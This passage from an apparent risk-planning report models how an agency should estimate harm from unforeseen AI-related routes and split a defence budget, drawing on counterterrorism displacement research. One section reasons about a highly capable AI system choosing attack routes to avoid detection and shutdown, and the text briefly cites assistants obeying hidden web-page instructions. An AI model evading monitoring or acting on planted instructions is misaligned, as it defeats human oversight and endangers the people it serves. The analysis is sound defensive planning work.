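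This reasoning has little effect on the agency's 16.7 percent. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the calculation is misguided, and that *v* would then average 50 percent. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 16.7 + 0.1 × 50, or 20 percent. But the same reasoning could greatly change the estimate for a listed route that an analyst has rated at one in 100 million. The agency should have a second team re-estimate its smallest numbers first, using a different method. Ord and colleagues note that a second argument reduces the danger of error only to the extent that it is independent of the first.

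### Counting each doubt once

These corrections overlap, and a cautious planner can easily apply several to the same doubt. The agency's *u* of 29 percent already includes an allowance for missing routes. If the agency then added a 40 percent loading for "events not in data" and treated all of that as unlisted too, it would count the same doubt twice and raise *u* to 44 percent.

The agency can prevent this by noting which events each correction covers. A route missing from the list belongs in *v*. A listed route that has never been used belongs under its own entry, even if the data provide no information about it. A possible mistake in an analyst's reasoning belongs with the number that the reasoning produced. If a correction fits none of these categories, the agency should be able to name an incident that only that correction would cover.

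### Updating the estimate

New incidents are the simplest case. Each unlisted incident adds one to the first number in the Beta distribution, and each listed incident adds one to the second. If one of the next 20 incidents is unlisted, Beta(5, 25) becomes Beta(6, 44) and *v* falls to 12 percent. If six are unlisted, it becomes Beta(11, 39) and *v* rises to 22 percent.

Old incidents should count for less when AI systems change. At each new generation of models, the agency could halve both numbers, which turns Beta(5, 25) into Beta(2.5, 12.5). The mean stays at 16.7 percent, but the next incidents have more influence on it. If six of the next 20 incidents were unlisted, *v* would now rise to 24 percent. Halving is an arbitrary choice, so the agency should make it before it sees the new incidents.

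A change to the list is more complicated. Suppose a search finds a route that the agency expects to cause 5 percent of incidents. If the catch-all already allowed for it, the agency moves those 5 points onto the list, and *v* falls from 16.7 to 11.7 percent. Karni and Vierø point out that a discovery can also leave a person's sense of ignorance unchanged or increase it. Mapping a new region of the Earth left less to explore, but discovering the structure of DNA raised questions that nobody had known to ask. The payments failure may also increase the agency's sense of ignorance, since it suggests that any industry relying on a single AI model could fail all at once.

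If the agency keeps *v* at 16.7 percent, the 5 points must come from the older entries. In their earlier article, *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), Karni and Vierø proposed that the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities. Under that rule, the listed total would fall from 83.3 to 78.3 percent, and an entry at 40 percent would fall to 37.6. Steele and Stefánsson argue that no such rule holds in general, and the agency's own cases support them. Learning that office assistants obey hidden instructions in web pages is a reason to raise the probability of other cyberattacks on AI tools, but it has no bearing on pathogens. Keeping the ratios is a sensible default when a discovery provides no evidence about the older entries.

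A longer list should not lower *v* if the agency has only split old entries into narrower ones, since the list covers no more than before. Adding a route after an incident is necessary, but it isn't a reason to lower *v* either. The payments failure, the hospital attack and the web-page attack each occurred once, so an agency that updated its list after every incident would still have missed all three.

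The share should fall when new entries cover incidents that the old list would have missed. The agency can check this by coding each new incident against both versions of the list. If the old list misses six of the next 30 incidents and the new one misses three, the additions have roughly halved the unlisted rate, although with numbers this small the difference could be due to chance. If both versions miss the same six, *v* should stay at the value estimated from the incidents.

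## Correcting for an adversary that chooses its route

The agency estimates that unlisted routes cause about 29 percent of the expected harm. That figure relies on records of accidents, which do not respond to defenses. Ice would have formed on the water intake at Wolf Creek no matter which pumps the plant had bought. But an attacker who finds one route blocked can take another, which is called *displacement*, so the unlisted share may rise as soon as the agency starts spending money to defend the listed routes.

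### Two routes and two kinds of attacker

Suppose attackers have two routes that do equal damage when they succeed. The listed route succeeds 40 percent of the time and the unlisted one 20 percent. The agency then hardens the listed route until it succeeds 10 percent of the time.

If attackers choose between the two routes at random, each route gets 50 of every 100 attempts. Before the hardening, 20 attempts succeed by the listed route and 10 by the unlisted one, so the risk per attempt is 30 percent and a third of the harm comes from the unlisted route. Afterwards, 5 succeed by the listed route and 10 still succeed by the unlisted one, so the risk falls to 15 percent and the unlisted route's share of the harm rises to two-thirds.

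If attackers always take the route most likely to succeed, all 100 attempts use the listed route at first, and 40 succeed. After the hardening, every attacker switches to an unlisted route, and 20 succeed. The risk falls from 40 to 20 percent, while the share of it that comes from unlisted routes rises from zero to 100 percent.

| How attackers choose | Risk before | Unlisted share before | Risk after | Unlisted share after |
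|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | 30% | 33% | 15% | 67% |
| Half at random, half take the best route | 35% | 14% | 17.5% | 86% |
| All take the best route | 40% | 0% | 20% | 100% |

The hardening happens to halve the risk in every row, but part of the spending does nothing against attackers who choose their route. They leave the listed route once its success rate drops below 20 percent, so lowering it further to 10 percent doesn't reduce the risk from them. Against random attackers, that last step still lowers the risk from 20 to 15 percent. A planner who relied on accident rates would therefore overestimate the benefit of the last step, which matters when dividing a budget.

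The adversary's choice of route also makes the historical record misleading. In the bottom row, every successful attack before the hardening used the listed route, so the planner would estimate the unlisted rate at zero just before it rose to 100 percent. A low unlisted rate among deliberate attacks may mean only that the listed routes were still easy.

The bottom row is an extreme case because it assumes that every attacker knows both routes and how well each one works. Suppose only 30 of every 100 attackers know the unlisted route. After the hardening, those 30 switch and 6 of them succeed, while the other 70 keep using the listed route and 7 succeed. The risk is then 13 percent and the unlisted share is 46 percent. Most of the evidence on how far real attackers fall short of the extreme comes from terrorism.

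### What happened after airports installed metal detectors

Airports in the United States and elsewhere installed metal detectors in January 1973 to prevent hijackings. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 to estimate how this and five other policies affected different kinds of international terrorist attack. They found that the detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which attackers barricaded themselves in with hostages. They also found that fortifying embassies led to fewer sieges but more assassinations in the long run.

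A 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley gives a better idea of the effect's size because it pooled five studies of airport security. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime prevention methods, the review found about 6.25 fewer hijackings per period after airports tightened security, and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The effect on the combined total was not statistically significant.

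This fits complete displacement but doesn't establish it, since the data may have been too noisy to reveal a real change in the total. Four of the five studies also used data from 1968 to 1988, so the studies are closer to repeated analyses of one episode than to separate tests. Other things changed at about the same time. US airlines had begun screening passengers in other ways in 1972, and the authorities were catching a growing share of hijackers.

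Enders took a stronger view, finding a one-for-one switch to other complex attacks and no change in the total number of incidents, according to Bocchino in *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, an article from the University of Alabama, where Enders was a professor. If that is right, the detectors may have increased the harm. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, report that terrorists switched mainly to kidnappings, which caused more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s. A count of attacks would not capture this difference in damage, and neither does the unlisted rate, *v*.

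Some hijackers kept targeting planes but changed their methods. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe plastic guns, which metal detectors could not find, and bottles of supposedly flammable liquid that hijackers threatened to ignite. Hijackings rose again between 1978 and 1981, partly because people seeking asylum in Cuba used such bottles to divert US domestic flights there. Everyone had hijacking on their list by then, but under the agency's coding rule, the bottle would count as an unlisted variant if the only planned defense was a metal detector.

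### Why displacement is often partial

Later findings were more mixed. *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) looked at terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived. These groups had the most reason to switch, so they are a good test of whether displacement is inevitable. Hsu and Apel found displacement in some respects and a "diffusion of benefits" in others, meaning that some attacks the detectors were not meant to prevent also became less common. For example, in Enders and Sandler's 1993 results, incidents involving diplomats fell along with hijackings after 1973.

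*Modeling Risk of Future Terrorist Attacks*, a research summary from START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland, falls between these accounts. The researchers concluded that metal detectors and legal measures had reduced hijackings but were not effective against other types of attack. A planner should probably treat partial displacement as more likely and complete displacement as the cautious assumption.

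Attackers may also stay with a hardened target because they value it highly. Enders and Sandler (2005) make this point about the United States after the September 11 attacks in *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography*. In the two-route example, suppose attackers value success by the listed route three times as much as success by the unlisted one. After the hardening, the listed route is worth 0.3 to them (0.1 × 3) and the unlisted route 0.2, so they don't switch. The hardening then cuts the risk from 40 percent to 10 percent.

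Enders and Sandler studied about 12,500 international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 2003. They found no clear shift in attacks from rich countries to poor ones after September 11, except in attacks that killed or injured Americans, though many people had expected tighter security in rich countries to cause one. They did find a shift from Europe and Africa to the Middle East and Asia, especially in attacks on American targets. Security may not have caused all of that shift, because the invasion of Afghanistan gave some groups new grievances, and terrorists who attack foreigners close to home don't have to cross borders. The data also end only two years after September 11.

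Displacement could be more complete among attackers who use AI than among terrorist groups. A group that has trained people to hijack planes needs new skills, and perhaps new members, to carry out kidnappings, while an attacker with a capable AI agent may be able to try a different kind of intrusion the same afternoon. Mandiant found that telephone phishing became more common in 2025 while email phishing declined. This looks like displacement, but cheap voice cloning could have produced the same trend even if email defenses had not improved.

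### An allowance for displacement

The agency can estimate how much displacement would change its residual share. Let *L* be the harm from listed routes, *U* the harm from unlisted routes, and *P* the listed harm that hardening would prevent if nobody switched. If a fraction *d* of the prevented harm comes back through unlisted routes, the new residual share is

*u* = (*U* + *dP*) / (*L* + *U* − *P* + *dP*).

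With $10 billion of expected harm and a *u* of 29 percent, *L* is $7.1 billion and *U* is $2.9 billion. If hardening would halve the listed harm, *P* is $3.55 billion.

| Part of the prevented harm that returns by unlisted routes | Total harm after hardening | Unlisted harm | *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.5 billion | $2.9 billion | 45% |
| Half | $8.2 billion | $4.7 billion | 57% |
| All | $10 billion | $6.5 billion | 65% |

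Even without displacement, *u* rises by 16 points because the listed harm has shrunk. Displacement adds as many as 20 more points. It affects the total even more, and in the bottom row the hardening does not reduce the total at all.

The airport studies don't justify choosing the bottom row. Terrorists who gave up hijacking turned mostly to kidnapping, assassination and other methods that any planner in 1973 would have listed. The evidence that attackers switch routes is much better than the evidence that they switch to routes nobody has thought of. If displaced attackers move from one listed route to another, the total harm is higher than the agency hoped, but *u* is lower than the table suggests. Suppose half the prevented harm returns, but half of that returns by other listed routes. The total is still $8.2 billion, and *u* is 46 percent instead of 57.

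Accidents do not shift to another route when one is hardened, so only deliberate harm can contribute to *d*. If a third of the harm that hardening prevents would have been accidental, *d* cannot exceed two-thirds, however determined the attackers are.

### Adversaries whose options people cannot foresee

Terrorists choose among methods that their opponents can understand, but a much more capable AI system might not be limited to those. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot imagine all of its possible strategies. A strong chess program has this property for a novice, since a novice who could always predict the program's next move could play as well as the program does.

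A system that is less capable than people overall can still surprise them if it searches for strategies where people seldom look. The testers who compared two red teams' lists would have little protection against this, because both teams consist of people and may share the same blind spots.

Yudkowsky also defines a strong form, in which the agent uses facts that people do not know. He imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. That person would understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but would not recognize the sketch as a solution, because it depends on facts about nature that nobody had discovered yet. This is worse for a planner than an ordinary omission, because even if someone suggested the right route, the experts would reject it as nonsense.

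Some narrow domains are exceptions. A person who knows the basic strategies of tic-tac-toe can draw against a perfect player, because the game has so few possibilities. Yudkowsky warns that this holds only if the player is confined to the game. A computer is part of the physical world, and he imagines one that turns its own transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. Whether or not the agency accepts that story, a system with no network access and a fixed set of permitted outputs leaves people fewer possibilities to consider, provided the restrictions work.

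Historical rates are not necessarily a floor. Even if people overlooked 17 percent of the routes that accidents and human attackers took, they will not necessarily overlook a larger percentage of the routes that a smarter adversary takes. Yudkowsky's definition does not imply that they will, because it concerns what an agent could do, while the unlisted rate depends on what the agent does. This difference supports three fairly good arguments against treating historical rates as a floor.

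### Whether historical rates are a floor

An adversary doesn't need an unlisted route if a listed one is good enough, and greater capability makes the listed routes work better too. Suppose a capable AI system raises the listed route's chance of success from 40 to 90 percent and the unlisted route's from 20 to 80 percent. A system that takes the best route still uses the listed one. The total risk has more than doubled, but the unlisted share is zero, so the historical rate would overestimate that share. Someone who says that "the historical rate is a floor" should therefore specify whether they mean the total risk or the share from unlisted routes.

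The incidents of 2025 and 2026 partly support this argument. All five fitted the broad headings on OpenAI's list, and the surprise in the Hugging Face break-in was mainly where the attack began. But the argument weakens as defenders improve. Once the listed route in the example succeeds less than 80 percent of the time, the system has a reason to choose another route.

New plans are also riskier for whoever makes them, because they are untested and a failed attempt could expose an AI system's intentions and get it shut down. Suppose a known route succeeds 20 percent of the time, while a new one would succeed 40 percent of the time if the reasoning behind it is sound and never otherwise. If the system gives that reasoning a 40 percent chance of being sound, the new route has only a 16 percent chance of success, and the system should prefer the known one. But defenders watch known routes more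 closely, so a system that puts avoiding detection ahead of success might prefer a less reliable plan that nobody is looking for.

The third argument is that new technology has to be built and tested in the physical world, where others may notice. Someone who took the air-conditioner sketch back to the 11th century would still need a sealed compressor, a suitable refrigerant and a source of power. Making them would take workshops, materials and many failed attempts, and the neighbors would notice. Intelligence can reduce the number of experiments a new technology needs, but some facts can be learned only by measurement. Defenders who cannot guess an attacker's plan may still see the attacker buying equipment or using a laboratory.

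This argument is strong for new weapons but weak for software and persuasion, where experiments can be quick, cheap and private. An AI system can test an intrusion on a copy of the target's software thousands of times without buying anything unusual. Limits on a single computer's processing power also offer little reassurance if the system can run on a whole data center.

These arguments show that the unlisted share could fall below historical rates, but they do not make those rates a good estimate. A capable AI system could raise the unlisted share by finding more routes or lower it by making familiar ones more effective, and the existing record contains no cases that would show which effect is larger.

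### Three cases for a planner

The agency can sort its expected harm into accidents, attacks by people who use AI, and actions by AI systems much more capable than the people defending against them, so that it doesn't apply one figure to very different threats.

The historical estimate deserves the most weight for accidents. The payments failure involved no adversary looking for a gap in the agency's list, so the rate at which past accidents fell outside such lists is a reasonable guide to whether the next one will. The main threat to the estimate is technological change, and the agency already handles this by giving old incidents less weight with each new generation of models.

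For human attackers with AI, the historical estimate is a starting point that goes out of date whenever the defenses change. The hospital attack and the web-page attack are examples of this kind of attack. Suppose the agency's 20 later incidents were 12 attacks, 2 of them unlisted, and 8 accidents, 1 of them unlisted. Starting from the same Beta(2, 8) for each group, the agency gets an unlisted rate of 18 percent for attacks and 17 percent for accidents. The two rates are almost the same today, but only the attack rate needs an allowance for displacement after the agency hardens a route. The agency should also check whether other kinds of incidents become more common in the months after the hardening, so that it can estimate *d* from its own attackers instead of from hijackers in the 1970s.

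For much more capable AI, the historical estimate is a very weak guide. The agency has no comparable incidents, and some arguments about what such a system would do support a higher value of *u* while others support a lower one. It would be more honest to try values from 10 to 90 percent and see which decisions change. The agency may still have good reasons to think such a system dangerous, just as a novice can be confident of losing to a chess program without predicting any of its moves. Those reasons help the agency estimate the total harm, but they are little help in dividing it between listed and unlisted routes.

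This ignorance matters more when the agency attributes more of the expected harm to such systems. Suppose it attributes $2 billion of its $10 billion to them and keeps *u* at 29 percent for the other $8 billion, before any new hardening. The overall share is then between 25 and 41 percent, which is narrow enough to help with many decisions. If it attributes $8 billion to them instead, the range is 14 to 78 percent. The agency's 20 coded incidents then hardly constrain the answer, and collecting another 20 like them would not help much.

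## Dividing a budget between hardening, resilience and search

The agency's combined estimate puts 29 percent of expected harm on unlisted routes. If each million dollars spent on hardening the listed routes removes about 4 percent of the remaining harm from those routes, and each million spent on general resilience removes about 1 percent of all remaining harm, the agency should split its 100 million dollars about evenly between the two. Both rates are hypothetical, and the split depends on them at least as much as on the 29 percent estimate.

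### A model with two kinds of spending

Terrorism researchers have studied a similar choice. In *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection*, Haphuriwat and Bier (2011) compare hardening individual targets with "overarching" measures that protect all of them, such as border security, public health and emergency response. They note that officials can fairly easily choose which targets to harden, but find it harder to compare hardening with, say, reducing the chance that someone smuggles weapons across the border. The agency can compare the two by measuring the percentage of harm that each removes per million dollars.

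The model below is this report's own. Suppose the agency spends *x* million dollars on hardening and *y* million on resilience. The fraction of the original risk that remains is

*R* = [(1 − *u*)*e*⁻ᵃˣ + *u*]*e*⁻ᵇʸ.

Inside the brackets, spending on hardening reduces the listed harm, 1 − *u*, but not the unlisted harm, *u*. Spending on resilience reduces both. The exponential terms give diminishing returns because each million dollars removes the same percentage of the remaining harm. With *a* = 0.04 per million, about 17 million dollars of hardening halves the listed harm. With *b* = 0.01 per million, about 69 million dollars of resilience halves the total.

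The first million spent on hardening removes about 4 percent of the 71 points of listed harm, or 2.8 points, while a million spent on resilience removes about 1 point. This advantage shrinks as hardening reduces the listed harm. Once listed routes make up only a quarter of the remaining risk, removing 4 percent of that quarter reduces the total by 1 percent, the same as resilience does. The agency should therefore spend on hardening until the listed share of the remaining risk falls to *b*/*a*, here 25 percent, and spend the rest on resilience.

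At that point there is one unit of listed harm for every three of unlisted harm. The agency started with 71 to 29, or about 2.45 to 1, so hardening has to shrink the listed harm by a factor of 2.45 × 3, or about 7.3. In general, the amount to spend on hardening is

*x* = (1/*a*) · ln[((1 − *u*)/*u*) · (*a* − *b*)/*b*].

The natural logarithm of 7.3 is about 2, and dividing that by 0.04 gives 50 million dollars. If the formula gives more than the budget, everything goes to hardening. If it gives a negative number, or if *b* is larger than *a*, everything goes to resilience.

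| Residual share | Hardening (millions) | Resilience (millions) | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 0 | 7% |
| 10% | 82 | 18 | 11% |
| 20% | 62 | 38 | 18% |
| 29% | 50 | 50 | 23% |
| 40% | 38 | 62 | 29% |

At 29 percent, the mixed plan leaves 23 percent of the original risk, compared with 30 percent for hardening alone and 37 percent for resilience alone. If the original expected harm is $10 billion, the mixed plan prevents about $700 million more than hardening alone.

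Giving resilience 29 percent of the budget, to match the 29 percent of the harm that is unlisted, would leave about 25 percent of the risk, slightly more than the even split leaves. Proportional spending does worse in the agency's case because it ignores how much each kind of spending achieves. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) found, in a different model, that the common practice of allocating money in proportion was not the best policy against either chance events or deliberate attacks.

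The formula for *x* does not include the size of the budget, so the agency should spend the first $50 million on hardening and anything above that on resilience. A cut from $100 million to $80 million should therefore come entirely from resilience. The model doesn't establish that $100 million is the right total. At these rates, the last million still prevents about $23 million of harm, which would be a good argument for a larger budget.

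A single hardening rate for the whole list is a simplification, since some routes are much cheaper to block than others. The agency can apply the same rule to each route, hardening it as long as another million dollars spent there reduces total harm more than a million spent on resilience.

### What search is worth

Suppose a search lowers the residual share from 29 to 20 percent, and the agency can harden the newly listed routes at the same price as the old ones. The agency could then reduce the remaining risk to 23 percent for about 75 million dollars instead of 100 million, so the search is worth up to about 25 million dollars.

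The value of the search depends heavily on the condition about price. The list now covers 80 percent of the harm instead of 71. If hardening becomes more expensive in the same proportion, *a* falls from 0.04 to about 0.0355 and the search is worth about 17 million. If nothing can harden the new routes, the search is worth nothing in this model, although the agency would know more about the danger.

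*A Decomposable Resource Allocation Model with Generalized Overarching Protections*, by Yolmeh, Baykal-Gürsoy and Bier, gives some reason to expect the price to rise. They modeled a country whose government can harden single assets, protect groups of assets within a city, or protect several cities at once. As they added assets to each city, the best plan shifted money from hardening single assets to the broader protections, until the split stabilized. A search that finds many routes, each needing its own defense, could shift the agency's budget in the same direction.

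A search may also find little. A search that costs 10 million dollars has to move about 4 percentage points of harm onto the list to pay for itself. If it will either move 9 points or find nothing, it needs at least a 43 percent chance of success. The agency can estimate that chance from earlier searches and from the overlap between two independent red teams' lists.

Removing one percentage point from the residual share is worth about 2.2 million dollars when the share is 29 percent and about 3.4 million when it is 20 percent. The value rises because unlisted routes dominate the risk that remains after hardening, so removing a point from a smaller share cuts that risk by a larger proportion. The remaining routes are probably harder to find, though, so a successful search is not by itself a reason to keep searching.

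After paying 10 million for the search, the agency should put 62 million into hardening if the search succeeds and 50 million if it fails. So it can commit 50 million to hardening and 28 million to resilience immediately, and hold back the remaining 12 million until it has the results.

### Attackers who choose their route

The model so far does not account for displacement. In the earlier two-route example, attacks succeed 40 percent of the time on the listed route and 20 percent on the unlisted one. If every attacker takes the route with the higher success rate, hardening helps only until the two rates are equal. That takes about 17 million dollars, and the other 83 million should go to resilience. This plan cuts the attackers' success rate from 40 percent to just under 9 percent, compared with 12 percent under an even split.

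The result resembles what Golany and colleagues found for sites under threat. Their best policy concentrates money on the sites where it achieves most when the threat is chance events, but spreads it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites when the threat is an adversary. The agency cannot spend money directly on an unlisted route, so once that route is the weakest point, it can reduce the damage only through general measures.

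Real threats usually include both kinds. Powell's *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007) considers bioterrorism together with natural outbreaks of disease. It also covers spending on borders or intelligence, which protects every site if it works. In the two-route example, the best split changes quickly as more of the attackers choose their route deliberately instead of picking at random.

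| Attackers who take the best route | Hardening (millions) | Resilience (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 55 |
| One in five | 35 | 65 |
| Half or more | 17 | 83 |

The agency may not know which row applies. Shan and Zhuang (2013) studied the losses from guessing wrong in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, using the same exponential form for the effect of defenses. In their model, a government divides money among 47 US urban areas and faces a terrorist who may or may not adapt to the defenses. They compared the losses from wrongly assuming that the terrorist adapts with the losses from wrongly assuming the opposite. Planning for an adaptive terrorist was generally better, even when the chance of facing a non-adaptive one was well above 50 percent.

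The agency's example gives a similar answer. If the agency plans for attackers who choose and they turn out to be random, their success rate is about 1 percentage point higher than under the best plan. The opposite mistake raises it by almost 3 points. Planning for attackers who choose is therefore better unless the agency is at least 72 percent sure that they are random. This applies only to attacks, and the agency should plan for accidents with the original formula.

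### When general measures do little

All of these plans rely on resilience working against routes nobody has thought of. If *b* is only 0.005, the best plan at a residual share of 29 percent gives resilience 29 million dollars instead of 50 million. If *b* is below about 0.0017, resilience gets nothing.

When *b* is zero, spending the whole 100 million on hardening still leaves 30 percent of the risk, almost all of it from unlisted routes. Another 100 million would remove only about 1 percentage point more. Successful searches would still help, but an AI system much more capable than its defenders might use routes that no search by people could find. It might also get around the general measures. Against such an adversary, no amount of spending on defense lowers the risk from unlisted routes.

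The remaining option is to prevent the adversary from arising. The model by Yolmeh and colleagues multiplies the expected damage from an attack by the probability that anyone attacks. Their defender treats that probability as fixed, but an agency that could halve it would halve the expected harm from both listed and unlisted routes, without knowing what any of the routes were. For a dangerous AI system, this would mean making it less likely that anyone builds the system or lets it operate without reliable control. Developers and governments make most of those decisions, so the agency may achieve more by informing them than by buying another layer of defense.

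If highly capable systems account for only a small part of the expected harm, a *b* of zero for them is no reason to stop funding measures that work against accidents and human attackers.

### Plans that fit expected threats too closely

A budget that is nearly perfect for the expected threats can do badly against others. Carlson and Doyle showed this in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* with a model of a forest on a 32-by-32 grid. A spark lands on one cell and burns every tree connected to it. The designer arranges empty cells as firebreaks so that as many trees as possible survive on average. The best designs have many firebreaks where sparks are likely and few elsewhere, which leaves some very large unbroken stands of trees.

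This works well as long as the sparks land where the designer expects. If they start landing evenly across the forest, large fires become more common than small ones. One misplaced tree in a firebreak can also let a fire through. Carlson and Doyle stress that the model does not realistically represent any specific system, so it can't supply a figure for the agency's budget. But a plan that spends the whole budget on four listed threats has the same weakness, and the agency would not notice it while attacks kept arriving by those four routes.

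The designer can give up some average yield for more protection. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, repeated the exercise with a designer who especially dislikes large losses. Very large fires became much rarer, while the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 for a more cautious designer. They conjectured that such forests would also perform better when the pattern of sparks changes, but did not test this. They warned that caution could reduce yield more in other models.

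In the agency's model, underestimating the residual share is somewhat worse than overestimating it. If the agency plans for a share of 29 percent and the true figure is 10 percent, it leaves 13.5 percent of the risk, compared with 11.2 percent had it planned for the true figure. If it plans for 10 percent and the true figure is 29 percent, it leaves 26.5 percent instead of 23.4 percent. The difference between the two mistakes is too small to justify always assuming a high residual share.

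An agency that distrusts all of its probabilities could use a different rule. Ben-Haim and Peled (2007), in *Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty*, argue that governments should "robust-satisfice" when they cannot attach probabilities to what might happen, which means deciding what result would be good enough and then choosing the plan that still achieves it if the estimates are badly wrong. Suppose the agency wants no more than 30 percent of the risk to remain. Hardening alone meets that goal only if the residual share is below 29 percent. An even split meets it for residual shares up to 42 percent, and the most robust plan, with 34 million for hardening and 66 million for resilience, meets it up to 44 percent. The even split is nearly as robust here, so the agency can spend the money without first choosing between the two rules.

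### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time. The two values for the residual share are the ends of the agency's range, and the other rows halve or double *a* or *b*.

| Input changed | Hardening (millions) | Resilience (millions) | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 23% |
| *u* = 11% | 80 | 20 | 12% |
| *u* = 48% | 29 | 71 | 32% |
| *a* = 0.02 | 45 | 55 | 33% |
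| *a* = 0.08 | 36 | 64 | 17% |
| *b* = 0.005 | 71 | 29 | 29% |
| *b* = 0.02 | 22 | 78 | 12% |

Varying the effectiveness of resilience, *b*, changes the split about as much as varying *u* across its whole range. The effectiveness of hardening, *a*, has a large effect on the remaining risk but a small effect on the split. The best plan spends less on hardening whether *a* doubles or halves, because very effective hardening removes most of the risk it can with less money, and ineffective hardening removes less risk per dollar.

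Yolmeh and colleagues also concluded that their model was "particularly sensitive" to effectiveness parameters, which planners often do not know with certainty. When they lowered a parameter for the effectiveness of city-level protection from 0.1 to 0.075, the best plan depended on the number of cities in a different way.

Moderate mistakes about the residual share add fairly little risk. If the true share is 29 percent and the agency plans for 20 or 40 percent, about 24 percent of the risk remains. Planning for 11 or 48 percent leaves no more than about 26 percent. A mistake about *b* can add much more. If resilience turns out not to work at all, the even split leaves 39 percent of the risk, whereas hardening alone would have left 30 percent. An agency with money for one more study should probably use it to test its general measures before refining *u*.

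Better models help only if planners use them to set budgets. In a case study of critical assets in Wisconsin, Haphuriwat and Bier found that their model's plan was in some cases substantially better than the historical budget. The data that Shan and Zhuang used suggest that grants can be far out of proportion to risk. In 2004, New York City had 52 percent of the expected property losses from terrorism among 47 urban areas but received 7 percent of the grant money. Fresno had about 0.03 percent of the losses and received 1 percent. Property is only one measure of harm, and defending New York may not have been the cheapest way to reduce harm, but neither point is likely to explain the whole gap.

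### When to move money

The agency should decide in advance what evidence would change the split. Otherwise, a dramatic incident will create pressure to spend on whatever just happened. The table shows how several findings would change the even split. The first four rows use the agency's own method for calculating *u*, and the first two also keep its assumption that unlisted incidents do twice as much harm as listed ones.

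| New evidence | Hardening (millions) | Resilience (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| One of the next 20 incidents is unlisted | 60 | 40 |
| Six of the next 20 incidents are unlisted | 42 | 58 |
| Unlisted incidents do half as much harm as listed ones | 85 | 15 |
| Unlisted incidents do 6.3 times as much harm | 22 | 78 |
| A fifth of the harm that hardening prevents returns by unlisted routes | 34 | 66 |
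| General measures work half as well as expected | 71 | 29 |

Data from twenty more incidents would probably shift only about 10 million dollars of the budget, while good evidence on damage could shift about 30 million in either direction. The agency may be able to get that evidence sooner by working out the losses from incidents it has already coded.

The displacement row assumes that a fraction *d* of the prevented harm returns by unlisted routes. The best split is then the same as with a residual share of *u* + *d*(1 − *u*), so a *d* of one-fifth has the same effect as raising the share from 29 to 43 percent. If *d* were about two-thirds, hardening would not be worth buying at all. Displacement to other listed routes calls for a different response, since the agency can harden those routes too.

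A single unlisted incident should move very little money. If the next incident is unlisted, the residual share rises from 29 to about 32 percent, and the best plan moves about 4 million dollars to resilience. That change would lower the remaining risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the cost of interrupting existing programs could easily outweigh the benefit. The agency could sensibly leave the split alone until the evidence justifies moving at least 10 million. But if the incident reveals a route that the agency can block cheaply, the agency should block it immediately.

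The agency also needs to check its progress, because the formula assumes that hardening works as planned. Each year it should estimate the share of the remaining harm that comes from listed routes. The next million should go to hardening if that share is above a quarter, and to resilience if it is below. If new estimates of *a* and *b* change the ratio *b*/*a*, the threshold changes with it. These rules apply to money the agency has not yet committed, since money spent on DNA screening last year can't be moved to backup equipment for hospitals.

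## Choosing general measures that help against unlisted AI routes

The agency's plan puts about $50 million into general resilience, assuming this will reduce harm from routes nobody has listed. Only some of the measures called general resilience do that. Patching a known software flaw, for example, stops only attacks that use that flaw. Comparisons of countries during Covid-19 modestly support the idea that broad capacity saves lives in an unexpected crisis, but they don't show how much harm each dollar prevents.

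### A test for calling a measure general

A measure is general if it works even when nobody knows the route of attack. The agency can test this by crossing out every mention of a cause in the measure's instructions and checking whether staff could still follow them. "If card payments stop, shops accept signed vouchers for up to $50" passes because it doesn't mention why payments stopped. "Reject orders for DNA sequences from smallpox" fails because, with "smallpox" crossed out, staff wouldn't know which orders to reject.

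The instructions can still name an effect, such as payments stopping or people falling ill. Most general measures therefore cover many causes but only a few kinds of harm. A food reserve doesn't help a pensioner whose savings have disappeared, so the agency needs several measures for different harms. It also has to check the details of each measure, since most types have a version that passes the test and one that fails.

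| Measure | A version that passes | A version that fails | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection by effects | An alarm when hospital admissions or failed payments rise sharply | A scanner for known malicious code | Misses slow or hidden harm |
| Limits on what one compromise can reach | A cap on what any AI agent can pay out in an hour | A block on one known type of fraudulent payment | An attacker may repeat the attack on each part |
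| Offline backups and manual operation | Disconnected copies of records, and staff who can work on paper | A tool that unlocks files after one kind of ransomware | Staff forget without practice |
| Reserves of food and medicine | Grain, saline and common antibiotics | Antiviral drugs for a single virus | Stocks expire |
| Spare response capacity | Nurses and engineers on call for any emergency | A team trained only for attacks on power grids | Looks idle in normal years |
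| Refuges | A sealed shelter with its own food, water and power | A blast shelter with a few days of supplies | Protects very few people |

Britain's stock of influenza drugs before Covid-19 was a reserve of the kind that fails.

Limits on reach are easy to put into numbers. The attacker who shut down twelve hospitals found passwords for all of them in one supplier's test environment. If the supplier had divided its customers into four groups of three, with separate systems and passwords, the same break-in would have reached three hospitals, cutting the damage by three-quarters unless the attacker could break in three more times. The limit is more dependable against accidents. If the banks in the payments failure had split their agents evenly among three unrelated AI models, one model's mistake would have stopped about a third of payments.

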